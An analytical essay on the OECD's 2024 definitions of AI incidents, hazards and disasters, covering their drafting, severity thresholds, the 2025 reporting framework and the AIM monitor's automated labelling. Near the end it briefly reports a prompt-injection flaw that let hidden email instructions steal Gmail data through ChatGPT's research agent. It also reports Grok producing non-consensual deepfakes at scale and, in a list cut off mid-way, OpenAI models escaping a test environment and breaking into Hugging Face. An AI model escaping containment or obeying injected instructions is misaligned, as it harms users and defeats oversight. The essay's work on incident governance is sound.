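# The OECD's 2024 definitions of AI incidents and AI hazards

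## What is the OECD paper, and how were its definitions written?

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) is a working paper that offers governments a common vocabulary for harm that artificial intelligence (AI) has caused or could cause. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental organisation that lists 38 member countries. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, two OECD staff members, wrote the paper after about two years of meetings with outside experts and national officials.

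The OECD defines five terms, three for actual harm and two for possible harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A serious AI incident causes more severe harm, such as a death. An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.

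No one is required to use these definitions. According to the OECD's guide to its legal instruments, its governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding but carry a political commitment. The 2024 paper is neither. A committee approved it, not the Council, and the OECD's catalogue lists it as a "Working paper". Perset and Aranda head each definition "Draft definition", describe the whole set as preliminary, and leave how to judge seriousness for later discussion. The Digital Safety Research Institute, two of whose researchers took part in the drafting, overstated the paper's standing when it announced it as an OECD "recommendation".

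Although the text is formally a draft, the OECD has already built on it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reprinted the definitions of incident and hazard with no change of substance and used them as the basis for a list of 29 items of information for describing an event.

Several jurisdictions were planning schemes for reporting AI failures, notably the European Union in its proposed AI Act, and each could have defined differently what to report. The OECD wanted to align the terms before those schemes started, so that regulators and companies could learn from failures in other countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal add that aligning them afterwards would be costly. The OECD also needed a definition to decide what belonged in the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), a public database it was building that draws on news reports.

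### The first consultations, 2022

An informal OECD group of experts on the classification and risk of AI systems had been working on incidents since 2020. The first consultation that the OECD lists among its key events was an "industry dialogue" about a planned global incident tracker, held in Singapore on 29 March 2022. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) includes the attendance list. Besides the OECD and its co-chairs, 20 organisations attended. Seventeen were companies, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba's Lazada, Mastercard, Singtel and several banks. The other three were Singapore's media and telecoms regulator and two universities.

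In May the OECD staff asked a new body, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), what an AI incident is, who should report one and to whom, what would motivate them to report it, and whether the law should require them to. The OECD had created AIGO a few weeks earlier by turning an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official one. According to the OECD, its members are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy, though the European Commission and groups for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers also take part. The experts decided to start by defining an AI incident.

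The drafters used a "strawman", a rough definition put up for others to attack. The experts saw it on 6 July 2022, and participants in informal workshops critiqued it on 19 July and 11 August. The attendees were largely different from those in Singapore. Perset and colleagues list the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, the US standards agency NIST, the think tank CEPS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the prize foundation XPrize, Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that predates the OECD's own. The OECD thus heard from industry first, then from regulators, standard-setters and researchers. Neither list includes a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation.

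In November 2022 the OECD's staff presented AIGO with a concept note on a common reporting framework. Under the note's first working definition, an event counted as an AI incident if developing or using an AI system had harmed people, property or the environment, or had infringed human rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

### What the participants disputed

Perset and colleagues published notes from these consultations, without attributing positions to anyone by name. Three of the arguments bear directly on the wording.

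Participants pointed out that it may be hard to prove that an AI system led to an injury, and they wanted guidelines to separate a system that causes an incident from one that nearly causes it or merely contributes to it. This is a difficulty for any definition that relies on the word "caused". For example, a bank may wrongly turn down a loan applicant because of a biased model, a careless clerk who followed its score, or both, and the applicant is in a poor position to find out which.

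Participants disagreed about whether infringements of human rights should count as harm. Some supported counting them even where nobody suffers bodily injury or financial loss, and some added that a reference to rights could cover harms that fall on a group but are barely noticeable in any one member's case. Several wanted to limit this to infringements with legal precedent. Others doubted that rights belonged in the test, because tangible harm can be so difficult to demonstrate. That objection seems to assume its conclusion, since the purpose of including rights was to cover cases without tangible harm. The practical worry behind it is stronger, because a database editor rather than a court would have to decide whether a violation took place.

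Participants also argued that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering information, and that near misses in particular would go unrecorded. They agreed that a voluntary system needs strong trust between the parties, because a company that reports its own failure risks its reputation. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of event. The same notes record an expectation that most reports would come from people harmed by AI, not from industry, and a call for whistleblowing channels to help them. A company's candour therefore matters less when there is a victim, but a near miss often has none, and the operator may be the only one who knows it happened.

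The participants doubted that they could agree on a short definition of "harm", and suggested a process in which affected people and responsible parties would assess it case by case. They also worried that a narrow reading of "AI system" would exclude programs such as smart contracts, which can trade cryptocurrency on their own without using any recognised AI technique. Neither concern changed the basic design of the final text, which has a fixed list of harms and applies only to AI systems.

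### The expert group and the stocktaking, 2023

In January 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Incidents. Its four co-chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Mark Latonero of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute. Tabassi and Latonero worked for the US government, and Orssich worked for the institution that had proposed the EU AI Act. Governments and international organisations supplied many of the members, and the OECD invited others for their expertise, according to *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023), a press release from ALLAI about its president's invitation.

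The group could only advise. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for such groups, members are unpaid volunteers who do not represent the organisation and cannot issue official guidance for it. The co-chairs aim for full consensus but can accept "rough consensus", which can mean as few as half the participants plus one. These terms date from July 2024, after the definitions were finished. If the same rule applied earlier, a wording could have gone forward over the objections of a large minority. The national delegates in AIGO provided a second check, discussing successive versions at five meetings between November 2022 and February 2024.

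The group's first publication was the stocktaking paper, which the OECD released on 27 October 2023. Its writers compared how existing standards, laws and risk frameworks (over 30, by Perset and Aranda's later count) describe things going wrong. Nearly all of them start from harm, but they disagree beyond that, for example on what "incident" means. In civil aviation, an incident is an occurrence *other than* an accident that affects or could affect safety. On the international scale for nuclear events, incidents run up to level 3 and accidents start at level 4. The International Electrotechnical Commission calls an incident an accident if it resulted in harm and a near miss if it did not.

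In all three of these fields, "accident" would be the natural word for an event that does serious damage, but the OECD chose "incident" for actual harm. Perset and colleagues argue against "accident" because it suggests that nobody meant any harm, whereas people who make malicious deepfakes and employers who secretly monitor staff with facial recognition act deliberately. "Incident" was also already in use in proposed AI laws and in the databases. The choice seems sensible, but an aviation safety officer who hears of an "AI incident" may well picture an event in which nobody came to harm, which the OECD would call a hazard.

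The stocktaking also revealed a problem with severity that the OECD has not solved. A word like "serious" is vague without a numerical threshold, but any threshold will be partly arbitrary, and a sum in US dollars means different things in different countries.

### Three wordings

The stocktaking paper contains both the definition from the 2022 concept note and a reworked version that the experts were then discussing. The table shows them next to the 2024 text, in paraphrase.

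| | 2022 concept note | Reworked version, printed 2023 | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An event | An event | An event, circumstance or series of events |
| Part played by AI | Development or use of a system | Development or use of a system | Development, use or malfunction of one or more systems |
| Link to harm | Caused | "[allegedly]" caused | Directly or indirectly leads to |
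| Harm to | People, property, the environment | People, property, the environment | Health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment |
| Rights | Infringement of human rights, as an alternative to harm | Infringement of human rights, as a way of causing harm | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, as a harm in itself |

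An earlier draft of the definition included the word "allegedly" in square brackets, which suggests it was still under negotiation. The word would have let an event count as an incident based on a credible claim, before anyone had established what the AI system did. It probably came from the AI Incident Database, which took part in the 2022 workshops and defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. The word suits a catalogue of press reports better than a definition that a government might attach legal duties to. That may be why it was removed, though Perset and Aranda do not explain the deletion.

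The 2024 text replaced "allegedly" with "directly or indirectly leads to", a phrase that also appears in the draft EU AI Act, one of the sources for the OECD's wording. The new phrase eases the problem of causation by widening the kind of connection that counts, rather than by lowering the standard of evidence as "allegedly" did. An AI system several steps back from the injury can now qualify. There must still be a connection, but the paper has no rule about how firmly anyone must establish it.

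The treatment of rights changed twice. In 2022, an infringement of rights was a separate ground from harm, so it counted whether or not harm followed. The reworked version replaced "or" with "including by", which made infringement one way of causing harm and left room to argue that an infringement without further damage did not qualify. The 2024 text rules out that argument by listing violations of rights among the harms. Those who had wanted to count intangible harm got most of what they asked for. The added reference to obligations under "applicable law" also gives assessors something more definite to check than a general appeal to human rights, though a human rights violation can count without a breach of those obligations.

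The other changes mostly widened the scope. The phrase "series of events" allows small incidents to add up to a serious one, and "one or more" systems covers harm that arises when AI systems interact. The definitions are neutral on whether reporting should be compulsory, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal describe them as suitable for both voluntary and mandatory schemes.

More people were involved by this stage, and Perset and Aranda thank more than forty contributors associated with the expert group. They came from governments, universities, standards bodies, companies such as IBM, GitHub and IKEA, and non-profits such as the World Privacy Forum and the Future of Life Institute. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Perset and Aranda also thank the OECD's trade union committee, which the 2023 paper's acknowledgements do not mention. The 2024 wording is also the first to include labour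 rights. The two may be connected, but Perset and Aranda do not record who proposed the addition.

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the paper by written procedure on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act. The OECD published it on 6 May.

The 2022 wording stayed in use after the OECD replaced it. In January 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) still quoted it as the OECD's definition, citing the stocktaking paper. The lag is understandable, because Agarwal and Nene had consulted their online sources in the spring of 2024, around the time the new text came out. But using the older wording can affect how cases are classified. Two of the cases they examined were complaints that Adobe and OpenAI had trained models on other people's images and videos, and they concluded that whether these count as AI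 incidents depends on the definition. The 2022 wording does not mention copyright, while the 2024 wording names intellectual property rights. Perset and Aranda also give training on proprietary information as an example of harm that can occur before a system is widely deployed.

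## What counts as an AI incident, and when is it serious?

Three conditions must hold before something counts as an AI incident under the OECD definition. There must be an event, a circumstance or a series of events. The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems must have led to harm, directly or indirectly. And the harm must belong to at least one of four categories, which Perset and Aranda letter (a) to (d):

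- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

### The event

Most incidents are events in the everyday sense, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest. Perset and Aranda do not explain the looser term "circumstance", but it seems to cover harm that goes on for months rather than happening at one moment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this a "standing condition" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They argue that the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, miss such harm because their reporting rules are written for discrete events. One of their examples is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of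 ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

The OECD's wording could cover a case like this, but the definition requires that AI led to the harm, and some of those users would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can determine from a single conversation whether the same thing would have happened without the AI.

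The phrase "series of events" leaves it unclear how to count incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), no current definition settles when one incident ends and the next begins, or whether a failure that recurs across many people or many copies of a model is one incident or thousands. In the OECD's own database, software groups news events with similar summaries and adds new articles to an event for four days, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a total from the monitor is closer to a count of news stories than to a count of failures.

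### The link to an AI system

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A spreadsheet formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits probably falls outside this definition, even if it does serious harm.

"Directly or indirectly" takes in a great deal. In the 2025 reporting framework, Perset and colleagues sort the possible links into six kinds, and a person filing a report can select several or add another. They count three as direct:

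- The system is the main cause, as when a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes.
- The system contributes, as when traffic software worsens congestion during an emergency.
- The system fails to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions.

The indirect links are misuse or overreliance, human error, and failure to comply with the law.

One example of human error shows how broad this condition is. An autonomous vehicle detects a collision ahead and starts to change lanes, but the driver, who has not noticed the collision, stops the lane change. The link to AI still counts, even though the mistake was the driver's. It is hard to think of a harm with an AI system nearby that would clearly fail this condition. Such breadth would be a flaw in a rule about who pays compensation, but it is more defensible in a scheme for learning from failures, where an investigator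 would want to know why the driver overrode the car. Calling something an AI incident therefore implies nothing about whether the AI or its developer was at fault.

Misuse counts for a similar reason. Perset and Aranda specify that "use" includes use outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, intentional or not. The definition is based on harm, and a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake suffers the same harm whether the image generator malfunctioned or did what its user wanted. Excluding misuse would also let developers reduce their exposure by describing a system's intended purpose narrowly. However, including it means that totals mix broken systems with abused ones, which need different remedies. The 2025 framework has a checkbox for wrongful or unintended use that would separate them, but it is optional.

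The definition covers "development", so it includes harm that occurs before release. Training a model is part of developing it. If the training data includes copyrighted works and the law requires permission to copy them, training without permission breaches an obligation that protects intellectual property, which is a category (c) harm. All three conditions are then met before anyone has used the model. Perset and Aranda say only that such training "could" infringe copyright. They are right to be cautious, because copyright law differs between countries and the same training run could be an incident in one but not another.

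### Which harms count

Some harms do not clearly fit any of the four categories. Perset and Aranda address many of these in a list of clarifications, which the table summarises.

| Harm | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm, harm to mental health | (a) | Part of the broader concept of health |
| Disruption of the financial system | (b), in some countries | Critical infrastructure often includes non-physical systems |
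| Harm to elections and other democratic processes | (b) or (d) | (b) where a country treats elections as critical infrastructure; elsewhere (d), as harm to communities |
| Hate speech, misinformation and disinformation | (c) | Linked to a breach of fundamental rights |
| Damage to a person's reputation | (c) | Linked to a breach of fundamental rights |
| Damage to an organisation's reputation | (d) | Harm to property |
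| Financial loss | (d) | Harm to property |
| Violation of authors' and personal rights | (c) | Breach of intellectual property law |
| Violation of industrial property rights | (d) | Harm to property |

Few people would expect damage to a company's reputation to be listed under "property". Perset and Aranda include disinformation only "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights", so an AI-written hoax accusing a celebrity of crimes fits easily, but one about a new species of whale probably does not, unless it does some other harm.

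An annex to the paper has a different list of seven types of harm: physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational, psychological, harm to the public interest, and harm to human and fundamental rights. The list comes from the OECD's survey of existing standards and laws, and it is used to describe harm, not to determine what qualifies as an incident. Physical and psychological harm fit mostly into (a), harm to rights into (c), and environmental and economic harm into (d). Reputational harm falls into (c) or (d), depending on whether the victim is a person or an organisation. Harm to the public interest also falls into more than one category, since the annex uses it for critical infrastructure, the political system and the "social fabric" of communities. Anyone converting records from one list to the other would have to check reputational and public interest cases individually.

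The same annex lists type as one of eleven dimensions of harm. The others are severity, who or what is harmed, geographic scale, tangibility, whether the harm can be quantified, whether it has materialised, reversibility, recurrence, whether the impact is direct, and timeframe. The definitions use only a few of these, and reversibility matters in only one category, as explained below.

### Two weak points in the ordinary definition

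The OECD's definition sets no minimum severity for an ordinary AI incident. Any injury, disruption or harm to property counts, so, read literally, the definition includes a shopping assistant causing someone to lose five dollars. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five severity levels, the lowest of which, "negligible", covers a brief, localised power outage or a financial loss of under $10,000. Either would be an incident under the OECD's definition if an AI system caused it.

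The lack of a minimum level of harm matters less in a database than in a law. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, and newspapers do not report five-dollar losses, so losses that small stay out of it. This filter is uneven, since a small harm involving a famous company may make the news while a larger one at an obscure firm does not. A government that required companies to report every incident would have no such filter and would need to set a minimum itself.

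The other difficulty is that category (c) counts a breach of certain laws as a harm in itself, even if nobody shows that a person lost money, became ill or noticed the breach. Perset and colleagues cite an AI system that works as intended but does not comply with data protection law. This rule covers the barely noticeable group harms that some participants in the 2022 consultations had in mind.

The clause on breaches of legal obligations makes the OECD's definition depend on local law, which is awkward for a text meant to align terms internationally. It also requires a legal judgement that many people filing reports cannot make. Gomez and colleagues raise this objection to a similar clause in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. To use that clause as a trigger, a company would have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of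 infringement in its own data. The OECD's clause is even harder to apply because it adds labour and intellectual property law and is not tied to a single legal system. It becomes easier to apply once a court or regulator has ruled, and the OECD plans to add such rulings to its monitor.

### What makes an incident serious

A serious AI incident must meet the same conditions as an AI incident for the event and its link to AI, but the harm must be worse. Category (a) requires a death or serious harm to health. One death is enough, and death is the only criterion that needs no judgement about degree. Category (c) requires a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of the law, and (d) requires serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Category (b) is stricter because the disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", a phrase that also appears in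 the EU AI Act.

Perset and Aranda do not explain what would make a disruption irreversible. The following example of a power cut shows why this matters. The example is invented, and the way it applies their wording is not an OECD ruling.

Suppose an AI system that balances supply on a regional electricity grid misjudges demand and blacks out a city for nine days before engineers restore full service. This is an AI incident under (b). The disruption is serious by any ordinary standard, but it does not reach the higher threshold in (b) because the engineers reversed it. If the nine lost days were enough to make it irreversible, every disruption would be irreversible and the word would add nothing to the definition.

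The blackout can still be serious because of its consequences. If a patient dies when her home ventilator stops, the AI system has indirectly led to a death, and the incident is serious under (a). If shops and factories suffer heavy losses, it may be serious under (d), which applies whether or not the harm is reversible. A nine-day blackout would almost certainly qualify under (a) or (d). The gap is more likely to affect disruptions whose consequences are hard to trace. For example, a national payments system might fail for two days, cause widespread alarm, and then recover with every payment eventually made.

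The clarification about elections has the same problem. Countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure would assess AI interference under (b), where it must be irreversible to count as a serious incident, while other countries would assess it under (d), where it need only be serious. This sets a higher threshold, probably unintentionally, for the countries that give elections more protection, unless they can show a serious violation of the right to vote under (c).

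An AI disaster is a serious incident that strains a community's capacity to cope "using its own resources". Perset and Aranda adapted this from the definitions of disaster used by the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. A disaster need not be large, because the threshold depends on the community. A blackout that a wealthy city handles with its own generators could be a disaster in a small town that has to ask for outside help.

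Every AI disaster must also be a serious AI incident, so an event can be a disaster only if its harm counts as "serious". If the blackout caused no death and no other serious harm in (a), (c) or (d), it could not be a disaster, even if the army had to bring in food and water. A blackout that bad would probably cause serious harm, though, since (d) includes harm to communities.

### Who decides what is serious?

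Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide when an incident is serious, because they think seriousness depends heavily on context and want each country to be free to choose which incidents to deal with. In the 2023 stocktaking paper, Perset and colleagues had already argued that a common definition must leave room for different legal systems, and they expected countries to weigh severity differently. As described earlier, thresholds are also hard to set because words like "serious" are vague and numbers are arbitrary.

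Gomez and colleagues point out that developers lack the measurable threshold they would need to apply "serious harm to a person's health", a phrase in the EU AI Act that closely matches the OECD's. They cite SB 53 as an example of the opposite problem, where numeric thresholds exclude serious harm. Its thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would meet neither.

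There are options in between, however. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, use several modest thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. These numbers are arbitrary too, but two regulators applying them to the same event would probably reach the same answer, which is the main purpose of a shared definition. The stocktaking paper reprints a five-level scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that is more specific than "serious" without setting sums of money. On that scale, harm is "moderate" if people are injured but not killed, "severe" if a small number are gravely injured or killed, and "critical" if many die. The OECD could have offered a similar scale as a default for countries to adjust.

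Any severity threshold should also account for small harms that add up. The OECD's definition allows for them, unlike the laws that Gomez and colleagues criticise for assessing each incident separately. They tested their own criteria on ten cases, including the mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. They judged that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the pattern as a whole would rate 4 or 5.

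The OECD has no rule for when to add incidents together, whereas DORA requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. It also has no way to add up different kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues found that the deepfake case scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any of them against the scale's quantified descriptions. The OECD's definition similarly requires at least one category of harm to be serious by itself, so a case with moderate psychological harm, moderate privacy violations and moderate damage to a community might never qualify as serious.

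### How the reporting framework records harm

The 2025 common reporting framework uses these terms in a reporting form. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible items from four sources, including the OECD's monitor and the independent AI Incident Database, and kept 29. Ten appear in at least three sources, and the other 19 fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the link between the AI system and the incident, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity and harm type.

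The form lists the seven harm types from the annex, plus "other", rather than the four lettered categories. Its severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The person filling in the form makes the judgement, and could be a regulator, an employee of the developer, a user or someone the system harmed. These people will not all mean the same thing by "serious", and the framework does not define it further.

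The choice of mandatory items makes this worse. Seriousness depends on the jurisdiction, yet the country where the incident occurred is optional. Figures for the harm are also optional, including deaths, injuries, economic losses and the number of people affected. A complete report may therefore label an incident "serious" and describe it without giving a country or any figures. If the number of deaths and people affected were mandatory where known, readers could ignore the label and apply their own threshold. Perset and colleagues say that those who adopt the framework may make more items mandatory, and the country and the harm figures would be good candidates.

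The OECD's monitor does not yet solve the problem either. When Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, its severity field mostly covered physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. The monitor's search page now has a filter for harm type that follows the annex closely and splits physical harm into death and injury. Users can therefore search for deaths, the one clear case of a serious incident, but they cannot filter for serious violations of rights or serious harm to property.

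## What is an AI hazard, and how is it told apart from an incident?

Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard in almost the same words as an AI incident, with the same four categories of harm. The main difference is that a hazard "could plausibly lead to" harm, while an incident "directly or indirectly leads to" it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, this is a hazard when the user spots the mistake and an incident when the user takes the dose and falls ill.

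A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. The definition's list of harms repeats the higher thresholds for a serious incident, such as a death, and adds a fifth item for disasters. Several smaller hazards can add up to a serious one. As with incidents, each jurisdiction may define "serious" differently.

Neither definition sets a minimum probability or a time limit. The 2023 stocktaking paper by Perset and colleagues had suggested reserving "serious hazard" for cases with a "high probability" of a serious incident. The 2024 wording is much broader, since a fatal failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening may well be plausible, though it is not highly probable.

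The 2024 definition of an AI hazard is narrower in one respect than a version printed in 2023, because it doesn't mention perception. The earlier version defined a hazard as a situation where the risk from an AI system, "or the perception thereof", was relevant to a possible harm. Under that wording, public alarm about a harmless system might have been enough to make it a hazard.

### Events, risks and lasting conditions

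The OECD's term "AI hazard" covers near misses, as well as risks to the extent that they could lead to incidents, so it can apply before anything has happened. Perset and Aranda say hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and may be present at any stage of its life. The stocktaking paper's examples are poor training data, which could produce a biased system, and a system's ability to draw conclusions without human review. Neither example is an event, so both must count as a "circumstance" under the definition.

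Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". It separates this from a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event, which can cause harm. On a building site, for example, a loose scaffolding board is a hazard, someone working beneath it is in a hazardous situation, and the board falling is a hazardous event. The OECD would call all three hazards if an AI system were involved. A count of OECD hazards therefore mixes defects with the events they produce, and one defect can be counted many times.

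A lasting condition is a hazard only while the harm remains potential. Gomez and colleagues distinguish OECD hazards from the "standing conditions" they describe, such as psychological harm among chatbot users, because the harm in those conditions is already happening.

### Why near misses became hazards

Perset and colleagues illustrate the distinctions with a self-driving car. The table shows how their 2023 working proposal classified each stage of the example, and how the 2024 definitions and the AI Incident Database's definition would apply.

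| Stage | 2023 working proposal | 2024 definitions | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with known defects are on sale | Hazard | Hazard | Probably not an incident |
| A car fails to stop at a junction, and no harm follows | Near miss | Hazard | Incident |
| A car fails to stop and hits someone | Incident | Incident | Incident |

The expert group began with four tiers: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. In a near miss, the AI system almost caused harm, and circumstances rather than safety measures prevented it. For the car at the junction, someone would have to work out how close it came to hitting anyone, and whether an empty road or an emergency brake prevented a collision. The experts merged near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to determine when an event had come close to causing an incident. The 2024 paper describes near misses as events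 that could have led to an incident, so the classification no longer depends on whether luck or a safety measure prevented the harm.

Merging near misses with other hazards avoids a difficult judgement but loses useful information. A defective car that runs a junction shows that the defect causes failures on real roads, while one in a showroom shows only that it might. Other fields track this difference. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules use near-miss data to manage risk. The OECD's 2025 reporting form has no near-miss option under severity, so readers would have to work out from the written description whether anything had gone wrong. A yes-or-no question about this would recover most of the lost information without asking anyone to measure how close the harm came.

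In their own framework, Gomez and colleagues instead ask whether a narrowly averted incident has revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries. One of their cases is an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. The framework classed the case as worth an alert.

The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms" and calls both incidents. Its editors can therefore include a case before anyone has established whether it did any damage, which helps when the facts are disputed. But readers can't tell from the word "incident" whether anyone was hurt. Incident totals from the two databases also aren't comparable, because the OECD would count the car at the junction as a hazard.

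### Is "could plausibly" clear enough to act on?

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US law under which developers of the most advanced AI would report incidents to the government within 24 hours. He considers using the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard to decide what they should report. He counts it as a strength that the definition includes near misses and other precursors to harm, as the rules in other dangerous industries do, and that it is broad enough to cover any threat to national security. It also covers matters he would leave out, such as breaches of intellectual property, but he thinks this would be fairly easy to fix.

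He mainly objects that the definition gives a company no clear procedure for deciding whether to report an event. He imagines a developer discovering that its system will be used to amplify a denial-of-service attack on a water treatment plant, flooding the plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty might not know whether this "could plausibly" lead to a threat to national security, especially if none of them understands cyberattacks or water systems.

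Nuclear and aviation reporting rules involve less guesswork. US nuclear operators must report any event that triggers a reactor's protection system. In 2024 one operator reported that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in if the core melts, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Aircraft operators must report an in-flight fire, without having to estimate what it could have led to, or a crew member too ill or injured to perform normal duties.

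Ortega is right about the contrast, but his example doesn't quite show what he intends. The OECD lists disruption of critical infrastructure as a harm, and an attack on a water plant could obviously cause it, so the staff need no expert to recognise an ordinary hazard. But they may be unable to judge whether the disruption would be serious and irreversible, or would make people seriously ill. The difficulty comes at least as much from "serious" as from "could plausibly", which is a problem more because it excludes so little. Any capable chatbot could plausibly help someone commit fraud, and a company that took the phrase literally might flood a regulator with reports.

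The natural reply to Ortega is that the OECD was defining terms, not setting rules about what to report. Perset and Aranda wanted to define the terms "without being overly prescriptive" and to let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. A regulator could adopt the word "hazard" and then list the hazards that companies must report, much as the nuclear regulator lists safety systems.

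This answers most of the objection. But Perset and colleagues' first goal for a definition and reporting framework was that it be "clear and operational", with criteria that put similar events in the same category. Even a vocabulary has to be clear enough for two people to use it the same way.

Ortega instead proposes that a company write a "national security case" before releasing a system. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The company would then report any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, it might claim that its system cannot help a non-expert intercept communications at a critical facility. If a user then got the system to coach them through such an attack on an electricity substation, the company would have to report it.

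This is clearer than "could plausibly", but it still requires judgement because Ortega does not settle how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. He acknowledges that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that a government body could review the documents to prevent this.

### How the OECD's monitor labels events

AIM, the OECD's public monitor, applies the distinction automatically to news reports. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day, in three steps:

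1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
2. GPT-4o, a larger model, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models label the individual articles about the event in the same way, and the most common label among them becomes the event's label.

If AIM first labels an event an incident, but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

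Taking the majority label limits the effect of one misleading article, but it can label an incident as a hazard. Suppose a hospital's AI system mixes up prescriptions. Two national newspapers report only the error, while a local paper also reports that a patient fell ill. The majority label would probably be "hazard", even though one patient's illness is enough for an incident under the definition. If the patient instead fell ill a week later, after AIM's four-day window had closed, the news would probably create a second entry and leave the first labelled a hazard.

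Some of the OECD's labels look wrong even on the facts in its own entries. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that let attackers steal Gmail data through hidden instructions in an email. OpenAI fixed it, and there was no confirmed theft. The OECD's entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), labels this an incident but explains that the flaw "could have directly led to harm", which makes it a hazard by the OECD's own definitions.

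It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. The OECD warns that AIM may contain errors and omissions, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figures, and nobody else seems to have published a test of the labels. The closest is a small check in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which compared a language model's classifications with those of a human panel. The researchers were testing their own tool, which they used only on the AI Incident Database, and they describe the result as a sanity check. The OECD could run a similar test by having several people label a random sample of AIM entries, which would also show how often people disagree about what is "plausible".

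Participants in the 2022 workshops asked the OECD to pilot its definition alongside AIM and then re-evaluate it. AIM has since applied the 2024 definitions to thousands of events, which amounts to a pilot. The OECD apparently has not re-evaluated them, since in early December 2026 its description of AIM still gave the May 2024 wording and did not mention a review.

### What the counts can show

Around April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. By early December, the OECD listed a combined total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The newest entry, dated 1 December, was titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". A forecast like this presumably counts as a hazard, which shows how broadly "could plausibly" can be interpreted.

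The ratio of incidents to hazards in AIM is a sign of how selective the news is. Many hazards never cause harm, so one would expect hazards to outnumber incidents, probably by a wide margin. Yet AIM has far more incidents than hazards, most likely because journalists hear about injuries and lawsuits more often than about failures that hurt nobody.

One event can also appear several times. AIM has at least four entries from July 2026 about OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models:

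- 23 July 2026: OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*
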